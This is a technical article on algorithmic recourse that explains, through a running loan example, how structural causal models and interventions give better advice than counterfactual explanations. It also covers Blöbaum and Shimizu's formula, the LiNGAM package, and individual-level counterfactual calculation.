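# Algorithmic recourse: using causal models to find interventions that change a prediction

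## What algorithmic recourse is and why it needs a causal model

Algorithmic recourse means finding and recommending actions that would change an unfavourable result of a prediction model. Lending is the standard example. A bank fits a model to its records of past borrowers, and the model turns an applicant's features (salary, savings, debts) into a score, Ŷ. The score predicts an outcome, Y, that the bank cannot yet see, such as whether the applicant would repay. The bank lends to applicants whose score reaches a fixed threshold and refuses the rest. Courts, hospitals and employers also use such models, in decisions on bail, medication and hiring.

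An applicant who is refused a loan may want to know why the bank refused, or how to get the loan in future. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, separate these questions because answering them takes different knowledge. Explaining the refusal requires only knowing how the model turns features into a score. Recommending an action also requires knowing what causes the applicant's features and how they affect each other. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, gives the example of a student who fails a multiple-choice exam. The student would have passed by answering A to question 3 and B to question 6, but knowing this doesn't help with next week's resit, for which the student should revise derivatives and integrals. Most of the fifty or so methods in the 2020 survey explain decisions rather than recommend actions.

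### From explanations to actions

Many of those methods build on an idea from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). A counterfactual explanation gives feature values that would have led to a different result. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The applicant learns this without needing an explanation of how the model works, which may have millions of parameters. The paper's formal definition also requires all variables other than the changed ones to stay constant.

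Many sets of feature values would bring approval, and Wachter and colleagues look for the set nearest to the applicant's own. Write x for the applicant's features, x′ for the alternative, f for the model and y′ for the score the applicant needs. They search for the x′ that minimises

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where d measures the distance between the two sets of features, and they raise the weight λ until the score comes close enough to the target. For d they suggest adding up the absolute changes in all features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies in the data. A change of £1,000 then counts for little in a feature that ranges widely. This distance also tends to leave most features alone, which keeps the explanation short.

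The smallest change that would alter a prediction may be impossible to make. Wachter and colleagues looked for such changes in a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For one Black student with an exam score of 28, the smallest change that produced an average prediction was raising the score to 33.5 and changing the student's race to white. This result is useful evidence that the prediction depends on race, but it is worthless as advice because the student can't change race.

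Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, built the missing restriction into the problem. They define recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model, and they search over actions. An action a is a list of amounts to add to the features, and the task is to

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x),

where +1 is the favourable result and A(x) is the set of actions open to a person with features x. Age allows no action at all. A doctorate allows one in a single direction, since people can acquire a PhD and cannot lose it. From the solutions Ustun and colleagues assemble a list they call a flipset, which shows the applicant several ways to reverse the refusal. One hypothetical entry cuts the number of credit cards from five to three.

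Ustun and colleagues' method covers linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold. For these models, an integer-programming solver, software that searches exhaustively over discrete choices, either finds the easiest action or proves that none exists. Without that proof, a search that finds nothing might have missed an action. In a test on credit-card records of 30,000 people, they trained nine versions of a model that differed only in how strongly the training favoured using few features. All nine had similar accuracy, but the versions with few features left some people with no action that would reverse the refusal, because of a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted. They point out that a lender could give these people recourse by recording recent defaults instead. A stricter threshold can also remove some people's recourse.

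Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, note that the 2017 method aims at a target score, while the later one only requires the model's decision to change. More importantly, both methods assume that a person can change each feature while the others stay fixed. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, call this the assumption of independently manipulable features.

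Wachter and colleagues made the assumption knowingly. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience, and that an important use of their explanations is helping people check their records for mistakes. The assumption is reasonable for that use, because correcting a mistyped salary doesn't change the applicant's savings. But an applicant who finds a better-paid job will probably save more too, and the bank's model takes savings into account.

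### Structural causal models

Predicting such side effects takes a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise variable. The noise variable stands for everything unmeasured that affects the variable in question. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use one with two equations. An applicant's salary is X1 = U1, so in this small model salary has no measured cause. Savings are

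X2 = 0.3·X1 + U2.

People save 30% of what they earn, and U2 covers everything else that makes savings differ between people, such as rent, thrift or an inheritance. A full model also specifies how the noise varies across the population. In the simulation, U2 follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of $2,500, and the average salary is $100,000. The causal graph has one arrow between the observed variables, from X1 to X2.

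The equals sign in these equations works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. Saving more money does not raise a person's salary, so rearranging the second equation to give salary in terms of savings would be valid algebra but a false description of causes.

An intervention, written do(X1 = c), sets X1 to the value c from outside. In the model, the constant c replaces the equation for X1, and every other equation stays the same. In the graph, the arrows into X1 disappear and the arrows out of it remain. Intervening differs from ordinary conditioning on data. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) gives the example of an espresso machine with a gauge that shows the boiler pressure. As long as the gauge works, its reading is excellent evidence of the pressure, but forcing the needle to zero doesn't change the pressure.

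Observing and intervening also give different results for salary and savings. If we observe that someone has 36,000 dollars in savings, that person most likely earns 120,000, because thirty per cent of 120,000 is 36,000. If we instead intervene to give everyone savings of exactly 36,000, written do(X2 = 36,000), the average salary stays at 100,000. The two operations agree from cause to effect in this model. People we observe earning 120,000 have the same average savings as people whose salary we set to 120,000. Beretta shows that this holds for any pair of variables with no hidden common cause. When something unmeasured affects both variables, observation is a misleading guide to intervention in either direction.

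A counterfactual concerns one person whose features we already know, for example what this applicant's savings would have been had the salary been higher. We hold the applicant's own noise fixed, so a thrifty person stays thrifty in the imagined case. Kaddour and colleagues explain that a calculation about an intervention on a population uses the noise as it varies over everybody, whereas a counterfactual first updates it with what the person's observed features reveal. This requires a stronger assumption. Nobody can observe the same person at the same moment with and without the higher salary, so, as Beretta stresses, no experiment can check the answer, and it depends entirely on having the right equations.

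### The loan example

In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a bank grants a loan when X1 + 5·X2 reaches $225,000, where X1 is the applicant's income and X2 is their savings. An applicant with an income of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores $75,000 + 5·$25,000 = $200,000. This is $25,000 short, so the bank refuses the loan.

Each dollar of salary adds one to the score, and each dollar of savings adds five. If the features can be changed independently, the applicant can close the gap by raising salary to $100,000 or savings to $30,000. The applicant therefore hears that a pay rise of 33 per cent or an increase in savings of 20 per cent would bring the loan.

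Both statements are true of the model, but the one about salary is poor advice. If the applicant's salary rose by 25,000, they would save another 7,500, which the bank's formula multiplies by five. Their score would be 262,500, well past the threshold. The applicant would have looked for a much better-paid job than the loan required, and might have given up on finding one. To match the explanation exactly, with a salary of 100,000 and savings still at 25,000, they would have to spend every extra dollar. That takes two interventions, do(X1 = 100,000, X2 = 25,000), and the second is perverse because it keeps savings from rising.

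In other settings the side effects work against the person. Karimi and colleagues imagine a team that wants a bigger harvest from its rice field. A model predicts the yield from temperature, sunlight, water supply, seed quality and other factors, and the team's easiest choice is where to plant. A counterfactual explanation might recommend higher ground, other things being equal. But each 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by about one degree Celsius, so the predicted yield may not rise at all. The team could hold the temperature constant, for instance with a heated greenhouse, but that is a further action with its own cost, and the explanation leaves it out.

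Plečko and colleagues give an example where we can calculate the shortfall exactly. A lender approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1, in some standardised unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 would seem to need 0.5 more income. But if spending rises by α for each extra unit of income, each extra unit widens the gap by only 1 − α, so the applicant needs 0.5/(1 − α) more. If the applicant spends half of any increase, they need 1 more unit of income, twice the original estimate. If α is 1 or more, no increase in income is enough.

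So the error can go in either direction, depending on whether the knock-on changes raise or lower the score, and a bank cannot correct for it with a fixed margin. Karimi and colleagues also prove that changing only the features a counterfactual explanation picks out leads to exactly the feature values it describes, in general, if and only if the changed features don't affect any others. The advice to raise savings to 30,000 meets this condition, since the only arrow points to savings. But limiting applicants to changing such features would be a poor general rule, because it would rule out looking for better-paid work, which may be their easiest option.

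The alternative is to choose among actions and use the causal model to work out the resulting features. Beretta compares the two approaches to two ways of helping a mountaineer find shelter for the night. One is to name the hut that is closest in a straight line. The other is to compare routes on a topographic map and recommend the quickest, which may lead to a different hut.

For the loan applicant, the causal model is the pair of equations for salary and savings. The bank uses it to find the salary c for which do(X1 = c) brings the score to 225,000 after savings rise with salary. That salary is less than 100,000 dollars. The bank can calculate the average result for everyone whose salary takes the value c, using the population average of the noise term U2, or the result for this applicant, using the applicant's own U2. The two calculations can give different salaries, because someone who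 saves more than is usual on 75,000 dollars needs a smaller raise.

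## Finding the value that brings the expected prediction to a target

*Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction* (Blöbaum and Shimizu, 2017) gives a method for calculating the salary in the loan example. The method works for any linear prediction model in a system of linear causes. It adds the prediction to the causal graph, finds the feature with the largest effect on the prediction, and calculates the value that feature needs for the expected prediction to reach the target. The causal graph and the strength of each arrow must already be known or be estimated separately from data.

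### Adding the prediction to the graph

A linear prediction model computes

Ŷ = ω0 + ω1·X1 + … + ωn·Xn,

where each ωi is the weight on one feature and ω0 is a constant. This has the same form as a structural equation, so Ŷ can join the causal graph as one more variable. It gets an arrow from every feature that the model reads, and the strength of each arrow is the feature's weight. The loan graph, which had one arrow of strength 0.3 from salary to savings, gains an arrow of strength 1 from salary to Ŷ and one of strength 5 from savings to Ŷ.

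The outcome Y stays in the graph as a separate variable, and its arrows can differ from those of the prediction Ŷ. Suppose a model detects an infection from a patient's temperature and the dose of a drug. The infection causes the high temperature, and the temperature helps cause the prediction. Cooling the patient would therefore change Ŷ but not Y.

Y also has to stay in the graph because effects can pass through it. If the drug fights the infection, it also lowers the temperature, which is an input to the model. A calculation that left out the infection would miss this effect.

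### Choosing the feature to change

The total effect of a feature on Ŷ is the change in the expected prediction when an intervention raises that feature by one unit. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) computes it for linear systems by multiplying the arrow strengths along each directed path and adding the products. Salary affects the loan score through two paths. The direct path contributes 1 and the path through savings contributes 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the total effect is 2.5. Savings affect the score only directly, with a total effect of 5.

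Regression gives the same number without tracing paths. Blöbaum and Shimizu regress the affected variable on the feature and the feature's direct causes. Including the direct causes removes the influence of anything that affects both variables, but including other variables can make the result wrong. For example, if we regress the loan score on salary and savings, the coefficient on salary is 1, because holding savings fixed leaves out the extra saving that a higher salary brings.

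Blöbaum and Shimizu choose the feature with the largest total effect, reasoning that it needs the smallest change. In the loan example this is savings, since an extra dollar of savings moves the score twice as far as an extra dollar of salary. But the ranking depends on the units. If the bank recorded salary in thousands of dollars and savings in dollars, salary would have a total effect of 2,500 per unit and would rank first.

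Comparing typical changes instead of single units avoids this. A rise of one standard deviation in salary changes the loan score more than a rise of one standard deviation in savings whenever the standard deviation of salaries is above 6,250 dollars, as it would be in most populations. Neither ranking accounts for how hard the change is for the person. Blöbaum and Shimizu note that a user can pick any other feature without changing the rest of the method.

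### Solving for the value

If the other features stayed fixed, we could find the value of feature Xi needed to reach the target prediction d by subtracting the other features' contributions from d and dividing the result by the weight ωi. For the refused applicant with savings of 25,000, this gives (225,000 − 5 × 25,000)/1 = 100,000, the same salary as in the counterfactual explanation. To include the side effects, we need the expected value of every variable after the intervention.

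This takes the average of each noise variable. In a linear causal model each variable with causes follows the equation

Xj = Σ bjk·Xk + Nj,

where the sum runs over the direct causes of Xj, bjk is the strength of the arrow from Xk to Xj, and Nj is the noise. Taking the population average of both sides, written E[·], and rearranging gives the noise expectation:

E[Nj] = E[Xj] − Σ bjk·E[Xk].

In the loan example, average savings are 30,000 and the average salary is 100,000, so the expected noise for savings is 30,000 − 0.3 × 100,000 = 0. If average savings were 32,000, the expected noise would be 2,000, meaning that people on average save 2,000 more than 30 per cent of their salary. The calculation uses only records from before the intervention, but its result still holds afterwards because an intervention replaces one equation and leaves the noise in all the others unchanged.

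After do(Xi = c), the expected value of every variable is a straight-line function of c:

E[Xj | do(Xi = c)] = μj + αj·c.

Here αj is the total effect of Xi on Xj, and the baseline μj is the average that Xj would have if everyone's Xi were set to zero. Blöbaum and Shimizu's algorithm finds these two numbers for each variable in causal order, so that it reaches a variable only after all of that variable's direct causes:

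1. For Xi itself, μ is 0 and α is 1, because its value is simply c.
2. For a root variable, one with no causes in the graph, μ is its ordinary average and α is 0, because an intervention on another variable can't affect it.
3. For every other variable, αj = Σ bjk·αk and μj = Σ bjk·μk + E[Nj].

The last rule comes from substituting μk + αk·c for each cause in the equation for Xj and collecting the terms that contain c. The usual causes of Xi don't affect its value, because the first rule overrides them, as the intervention does.

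The prediction is a weighted sum of the features, so its expected value is

E[Ŷ | do(Xi = c)] = ω0 + ω·μ + (ω·α)·c,

where ω·μ means ω1·μ1 + ω2·μ2 and so on, and ω·α likewise. Y is in the graph but the model doesn't read it, so it has a weight of zero. Setting this expression equal to d and solving for c gives

c = (d − ω0 − ω·μ)/(ω·α).

For an intervention on salary in the loan example, salary has μ = 0 and α = 1. Savings have α = 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and μ = 0.3 × 0 + 0 = 0. The weights on salary and savings are 1 and 5, and the constant is zero, so c = 225,000/(1 + 5 × 0.3) = 225,000/2.5 = 90,000. This is 10,000 less than the answer that ignores salary's effect on savings.

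When we intervene on savings, salary keeps its average of 100,000 because it is a root variable, so c = (225,000 − 100,000)/5 = 25,000. The refused applicant already has savings of 25,000. The formula is correct, but it gives the savings everyone would need for the population's average score to reach 225,000. Our applicant earns 75,000, which is less than the average. Blöbaum and Shimizu let the user replace the averages in μ with a person's known values. With a salary of 75,000, the formula gives 30,000.

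They also state the problem more generally, as finding the c that minimises the squared difference between the expected prediction and d. For linear models this gives the same formula, but it also allows constraints and non-linear models. *Estimating individual-level optimal causal interventions combining causal models and machine learning models* (2021) covers non-linear models and non-linear causal relationships. It finds the best value for an individual person by gradient descent, which improves a first guess in small steps.

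The linear formula applies unchanged to logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no predictions, because the model is linear in the log-odds. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of one result's probability to the other's. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and log-odds of 3 mean a probability of about 95 per cent. The target d is a log-odds value, so a higher d requires a more confident classification.

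### How many people reach the threshold

At a salary of 90,000 the average score equals the bank's threshold, so only about half of people would get the loan. Savings vary between people on the same salary with a standard deviation of 2,500 dollars, which the bank's formula multiplies by five, so scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of 12,500. If we set everyone's salary to c, the share who reach the threshold is

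Φ((2.5·c − 225,000)/12,500),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean.

| Salary set to | Average score | Share reaching 225,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 85,000 | 212,500 | 16% |
| 90,000 | 225,000 | 50% |
| 95,000 | 237,500 | 84% |
| 96,400 | 241,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 250,000 | 98% |

For a 90 per cent chance of approval, the average score has to be 1.28 standard deviations, or about 16,000 points, above the threshold. This raises the target d from 225,000 to 241,000 and the required salary to about 96,400. Advice to earn 90,000 would be easier to follow, but half the people who followed it would be refused again.

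Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, build such a margin into the recourse problem. They require the expected prediction to exceed the threshold by γ standard deviations of the prediction, where the user chooses γ. With γ = 0 the expected prediction only has to reach the threshold, and larger values are more cautious. In the loan example, γ = 1.28 gives a salary of 96,400 and γ = 2 gives 100,000. The size of the margin depends on the action. It is zero for someone who fixes both salary and savings, because the prediction then has no variance.

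A margin of γ standard deviations guarantees a particular success rate only if the predictions follow a known distribution, such as the normal, for which a margin of 2.5 would give over 99 per cent. In one test on simulated loan data with seven variables, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues set γ to 2.5 and gave the method the true causal model. The method chose actions by their average effect on people similar to the applicant. The recommended actions worked for 93 per cent of people when the predictor was a logistic regression, 95 per cent when it was a neural network and 98 per cent when it was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

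People who ask for recourse also differ from the population in the table, because the bank has already refused them. People who earn 88,000 have an average score of 220,000, and those the bank refuses mostly save less than is usual for that salary. If the refused group's salaries rose to 90,000 and their saving habits stayed the same, only about 24 per cent of them would reach the threshold, compared with 50 per cent of the whole population.

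### When no value reaches the target

The formula for c divides by ω·α, the total effect of the chosen feature on the prediction. If this is zero, the average prediction is the same at every value of the feature, and the formula is undefined. This can happen even when the feature has a large weight, if its side effects cancel its direct effect.

In the lending example of Plečko and colleagues, a lender requires income to exceed spending by 1. Suppose spending rises by s for each extra unit of income. The weights are 1 on income and −1 on spending, and the total effects of income on these two variables are 1 and s, so ω·α = 1 − s. Both variables have an average of zero in their model, so the formula gives c = 1/(1 − s).

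If people spend half of any extra income (s = 0.5), c is 2. Income in this model has a standard deviation of 1, so this is a high income but not an absurd one. At s = 0.9 the formula gives 10, and at s = 0.95 it gives 20, an income nobody has. At s = 1 the denominator is zero, and no income is enough. When ω·α is close to zero, a small error in the estimate of s also changes the advice a lot.

Plečko and colleagues also report no solution when s is above 1, but lowering income works in that case. Their applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. If s were 1.5 and income fell by 1, to 0, spending would fall by 1.5, to −1. (The units are standardised, so −1 means below-average spending, not negative spending.) Income would then exceed spending by exactly 1, and the lender would approve the loan.

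The formula also gives this solution: at s = 1.5, c = −2, an income two standard deviations below the average. This solves the equation, but a pay cut is not reasonable advice for a refused applicant. Anyone who uses the formula should therefore check the direction of the change as well as the size of the denominator.

### Tests on simulated graphs and cars

Blöbaum and Shimizu tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated causal graphs. Each had 70 variables, 20 of them root variables, and all the relationships were linear. For each graph they picked one variable at random as the outcome and labelled every sample 1 or 0, depending on whether that variable was above its median. They trained a logistic regression on 1,000 samples to predict the label from the other variables.

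They then intervened on the feature with the largest total effect, setting it either to the value from their formula or to the value from a non-causal calculation that holds the other features fixed. Because they had generated the graphs themselves, they could simulate each intervention and draw 1,000 new samples. Before any intervention, about half of the samples belonged to class 1. As they raised the target log-odds, the share that the model put in class 1 kept rising with their formula but stayed at about 68 per cent with the non-causal calculation.

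The algebra suggests why it stopped rising. For a high target, the calculation that ignores causation sets the feature to roughly d/ωi, which makes the expected prediction roughly d·(ω·α)/ωi. A higher target therefore pushes nearly every sample into class 1 if the total effect ω·α has the same sign as the weight ωi, and into class 0 if the signs differ. A plateau of 68 per cent would mean that the signs agreed in about two thirds of the graphs. In the other third, changing the feature in the direction given by the model's weight would have moved the prediction the wrong way, and a higher target would have moved it further.

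The equations in this test were linear, as the method assumes. Testing the method on real data is harder, because someone would have to carry out the interventions and collect new records. Blöbaum and Shimizu instead checked whether its suggestions made sense for a well-known dataset of 398 car models, leaving out six with missing values. They predicted fuel economy in miles per gallon from the number of cylinders, weight, engine displacement, horsepower and acceleration. They estimated the causal graph with LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), which can work out the direction of linear causes when the noise is not normally distributed.

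The number of cylinders had the largest total effect on predicted fuel economy. The method gave eight cylinders for 15 miles per gallon, six for 21 and four for 30, which fits the cars in the data. Ignoring causation gave nonsensical results, such as a negative number of cylinders. The method's results are plausible but weak evidence that it works, since nobody built a car to check them. Cars with fewer cylinders tend to use less fuel, so a formula can give sensible numbers even if the causal graph is wrong.

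### The function in the LiNGAM package

Shimizu also co-wrote free software that implements the method. *Python package for causal discovery based on LiNGAM* (Ikeuchi, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the software. The user first supplies a causal model, either one that the package has estimated or a matrix of arrow strengths based on expert knowledge. According to LiNGAM's *CausalEffect* reference page, the function for finding c then needs the data, the outcome column, the prediction model, the column of the feature to change, and the target prediction. LiNGAM's tutorial *Causal Effect on predicted variables* applies the function to the car data. For a target of 15 miles per gallon, the function returns 7.871 cylinders.

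The function can return an impossible value, such as 7.871 cylinders, because it does not round its answer or keep it within a possible range. Blöbaum and Shimizu point out that their formula has no limits on the values of any variable, and they left this to future work. The answer changes linearly with the target, and the line through the answers for 15 and 30 miles per gallon falls below zero cylinders well before 60 miles per gallon. The variables that change as a result of the intervention can also take impossible values. Looking only at c won't reveal these, so it is worth calculating μj + αj·c for every variable in the graph.

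The function accepts only linear regression. It rejects any model that can give probabilities, including logistic regression, although the 2017 algorithm covers logistic regression through the log-odds. The LiNGAM source code uses only the weights and the constant from the prediction model, so a user can get around this restriction by passing an object that contains just these numbers from a logistic regression and giving the target as log-odds.

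The code can also misidentify root variables. Each row of the matrix lists the strengths of the arrows into one variable, so a root variable has a row of zeros. The function treats a variable as a root if its row sums to zero, but strengths of 1 and −1 also sum to zero. Suppose the graph includes a monthly surplus, equal to income minus spending plus some noise. Its row contains 1 for income and −1 for spending, so the function treats surplus as a root variable, unaffected by changes in income.

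If people spend half of any extra income, the true effect of income on surplus is 0.5 per unit, but the function uses 0. When the prediction model takes only the surplus as input, the function divides by zero, so the user can see that something is wrong. When the model also takes income as input, the function returns a wrong number without a warning. Estimated strengths will almost never cancel exactly, but strengths that a user types in can, because they are often round numbers. Adding up absolute values would solve the problem, and the code already does this when it works out the causal order.

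A separate function ranks the features and also accepts non-linear models. It sets each variable to its average, then to one standard deviation above and one below, works out the effects on the other variables, and records how much the prediction changes. Because the function changes each variable by one standard deviation, the ranking doesn't depend on units. The function also calculates a result for the outcome Y, which can rank first if Y affects some of the features, so the user should exclude Y before choosing.

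### Predictions that are probabilities

The ranking function makes one prediction, for an imaginary person whose features all have their average post-intervention values. This equals the average prediction over everyone if the model is linear, but generally not if the model gives probabilities.

Suppose that after an intervention one borrower has log-odds of 0 and another has log-odds of 4. The model gives them probabilities of 50 and 98 per cent, which average 74 per cent. Their average log-odds are 2, which corresponds to 88 per cent. The results differ because probability rises quickly around 50 per cent and then levels off towards 100. Compared with log-odds of 2, the second borrower's log-odds add only 10 percentage points, while the first borrower's take away 38. Choosing c so that the average log-odds are 2 therefore does not bring the average probability to 88 per cent.

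Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues estimate the expected prediction by simulation. They draw 100 sets of values for the variables that the action affects, run the prediction model on each set, and average the results. If the prediction model is smooth, they find the best value for the action by adjusting it step by step. For a random forest, whose predictions change in jumps, they try ten values of each feature and keep the best one that meets the target.

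Most people can be rejected even when the average probability is high. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose probability of repaying is at least 50 per cent, and an action leaves four applicants with probabilities of 100, 45, 45 and 45 per cent. The average is about 59 per cent, but the bank approves only one applicant. If the aim is a particular chance of approval, it is better to calculate the share of simulated applicants who pass the threshold and raise c until that share is large enough.

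## Calculating the effect for one person

A salary of 90,000 dollars brings the average score to the bank's threshold, but the refused applicant has savings of 25,000, while people who earn 75,000 have 22,500 on average. The bank can estimate this applicant's score more accurately by using the applicant's own noise instead of the expected noise. This assumes that whatever makes the applicant save more than usual will still do so after a pay rise.

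### Abduction, action and prediction

Karimi and colleagues use a three-step procedure to calculate the effect of an action on one person. It comes from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of structural causal models.

1. Abduction works out the person's noise values from their observed features. Salary has no measured cause in the loan model, so U1 is simply 75,000. For savings, U2 = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
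2. Action replaces the equation of each variable that the person changes. For do(X1 = c), the equation X1 = c takes the place of X1 = U1, and savings keep their old equation.
3. Prediction recalculates every variable in causal order, using the new equations and the noise values from the first step. Savings become 0.3·c + 2,500.

The applicant's score is then c + 5 × (0.3·c + 2,500) = 2.5·c + 12,500, which reaches 225,000 at a salary of 85,000. Savings rise to 28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. Blöbaum and Shimizu's formula gives the same answer if we replace the expected noise with the applicant's own noise of 2,500.

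Anyone in this model needs a salary of 90,000 − 2·U2, so each extra dollar of unexplained savings lowers the required salary by two dollars. A second refused applicant who also earns 75,000 but has only 20,000 in savings would have a U2 of −2,500, and so would need a salary of 95,000.

| Method | Salary for the applicant with savings of 25,000 | Salary for the applicant with savings of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
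| Ignore causation | 100,000 | 125,000 |
| Use the average noise | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Use the person's own noise | 85,000 | 95,000 |

Using the average noise leads to the same advice for both applicants, to earn 90,000, and it is wrong for both. At that income, the first applicant scores 237,500 and has earned 5,000 more than necessary. The second scores 212,500, and the bank refuses the loan again.

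In a linear model, we can find the raise an applicant needs without calculating their noise, because the noise is the same before and after the action and cancels out of the difference. Each dollar of salary adds 2.5 points in total, so the first applicant, who is 25,000 points short, needs a raise of 25,000/2.5 = $10,000. The second is 50,000 points short and needs $20,000.

To get a single answer from abduction, Karimi and colleagues assume that no unmeasured factor affects more than one of the variables and that only one set of noise values fits a person's features. Using the result as a forecast also requires those values to stay the same until the person applies again, and a rise in rent would change them.

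### Additive noise

The cancelling doesn't depend on straight lines. It works in any additive noise model, where each variable follows

Xi = fi(direct causes of Xi) + Ui

and the function fi can have any shape. Write pa for the observed values of the direct causes and pa′ for their values after the action. Abduction gives ui = xi − fi(pa), and prediction gives xi′ = fi(pa′) + ui. Putting the first into the second gives

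xi′ = xi + fi(pa′) − fi(pa).

The new value of a feature that the person doesn't act on is therefore its old value plus the change in its function's output. The applicant's new savings are 25,000 + 0.3 × 85,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 28,000.

Karimi and colleagues also tried the formula on German credit records, using equations they fitted by linear regression. In their causal graph, the amount of credit affects the repayment period, which the applicant can't set directly. The prediction model classed a 32-year-old man with a credit of $1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. Waiting a year and borrowing $800 less was one way to reverse this. These changes would also shorten his repayment period from 24 months to 22.

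If the function is curved, the same raise has different effects at different salaries. Suppose that better-paid people save a larger share of what they earn, so that average savings are X1²/250,000. This is still 22,500 at a salary of 75,000, and the applicant's noise is still 2,500. A raise to 85,000 now increases savings by 6,400 instead of 3,000, and the applicant needs a salary of only about 81,100.

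The three steps also work for some models in which the noise is not additive. Suppose thrift changes the share of salary a person saves, so that the first applicant always saves a third of it and the second always saves 26.7 per cent. Abduction now finds each person's share, and the salaries they need are about 84,400 and 96,400. These are close to the earlier answers because the raises are fairly small. The two models would differ more for a larger raise, because the effect of thrift on savings grows with salary in this model but stays at 2,500 in the earlier one.

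### Hard and additive interventions

So far, acting on a variable has meant cutting it off from its usual causes. Karimi and colleagues call this a structural or hard intervention, and point out that many real actions don't work this way. An applicant who borrows money from family to increase their bank balance would normally also keep saving part of their salary, so the borrowed money adds to those savings. This is an additive or soft intervention, which leaves the variable's usual causes in effect.

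If δi is the amount by which the person deliberately changes feature i, a hard intervention gives

xi′ = xi + δi,

and an additive intervention gives

xi′ = xi + δi + fi(pa′) − fi(pa).

The additive formula has the same last two terms as the formula for an untouched feature, because the causes of feature i still affect it.

The two formulas give the same result unless the action also changes one of the causes of feature i. If the applicant stays in the same job, they need 5,000 more in savings under either formula. If they instead get a raise to 80,000 and borrow the rest, savings have to reach 29,000, because 80,000 + 5 × 29,000 = 225,000. The hard formula then gives δ = 4,000, while the additive formula gives δ = 2,500, because the raise itself adds 1,500 to savings. An applicant who borrowed 4,000 and kept saving as before would have borrowed 1,500 more than necessary.

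Sometimes the person can choose the kind of intervention. The rice growers can let altitude determine the temperature of their field, or they can override it with a climate-controlled greenhouse, which is a hard intervention. In other cases there is no choice. A dose of insulin is always additive, because it adds to the insulin in a diabetic patient's blood and can't switch off the body's own regulation of it. An amputation is always a hard intervention. Karimi and colleagues therefore say that whoever sets up the calculation should decide the kind of intervention for each variable beforehand, based on what the variable means, since the causal model does not contain this information.

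Some actions also change several variables at once. A better-paid job raises the applicant's income but may reset their length of employment to zero, and a bank's model may use both. Moving a rice field changes its altitude, sunlight and rainfall. A calculation that changes only income, or only altitude, leaves out part of the action. We can include the rest by intervening on all the affected variables together, if we know how much the action changes each one.

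### Searching for the value in non-linear models

If the savings function is curved, we can still find the required salary by solving a quadratic equation. When the prediction model is a neural network and several relationships between the features are curved, there is usually no formula for the answer, so a computer has to search for it.

*Estimating individual-level optimal causal interventions combining causal models and machine learning models* does this for one individual at a time. The method first trains a machine learning model to predict the variable of interest, and then estimates the causal structure of the variables from data. It joins the two into a single causal model, as Blöbaum and Shimizu did for linear models. But where they used the expected prediction, the 2021 method uses the individual's own counterfactual prediction, and looks for the c that brings it closest to the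 target d by minimising

(Ŷ(c, u) − d)²,

where u stands for the individual's noise values and Ŷ(c, u) is the prediction for this individual after do(Xi = c).

It searches by gradient descent. At each step it calculates the slope of the squared error with respect to c, then moves c in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to the slope. For the applicant with the curved savings function, the score in thousands of dollars is c + c²/50 + 12.5 and the target is 225. At the starting salary of 75, the score is 200 and each extra unit of salary adds about 4 to it. The slope of the squared error is therefore 2 × (200 − 225) × 4 = −200. With a step size of 0.02, the salary rises by 4 to 79. The next steps bring it to 80.4, 80.9 and 81.0, and it settles at about 81.07, the solution of the quadratic equation.

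The steps get smaller as the error shrinks, so the search slows down near the answer. But each step uses only the slope at the current value of c. If the prediction rises, dips and rises again as c increases, the search can stop at the first peak and miss a higher salary that reaches the target. Starting from several values reduces this risk. The method also requires continuous variables, so it can be used to choose a salary but not to choose between renting and owning a home.

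The experiments used real data and artificial data from non-linear causal structures. The paper reports that joining the causal model to the prediction model made the estimated interventions more accurate. Artificial data are the stronger test of a claim about individuals, because the experimenter knows the equations and every individual's noise, and can calculate exactly what each intervention would have done.

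Minimising the squared error suits a factory that wants a temperature of exactly 200 degrees. It suits a loan applicant less well, because scoring above the threshold does no harm. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues instead treat the threshold as a constraint and minimise the cost of the action. They combine the two in one expression,

cost + λ × (shortfall of the expected prediction below the threshold),

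and the computer lowers this expression by adjusting the action while it raises it by adjusting λ. As long as the action falls short, λ grows, and the search puts more weight on closing the gap. They run a separate search for each set of features that the person might change.

The search also has to work when a person's noise is uncertain and the expected prediction is an average over random draws. Drawing new random numbers at every step would make it hard to tell whether a better average came from the action or from chance. The method therefore keeps the same random numbers throughout, and the model shifts and stretches them to produce each draw. For someone whose saving habits we don't know, savings at salary c are 0.3·c + 2,500·z, where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. With z held fixed, an extra dollar of salary adds 30 cents to savings, and the computer can calculate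 the slope.

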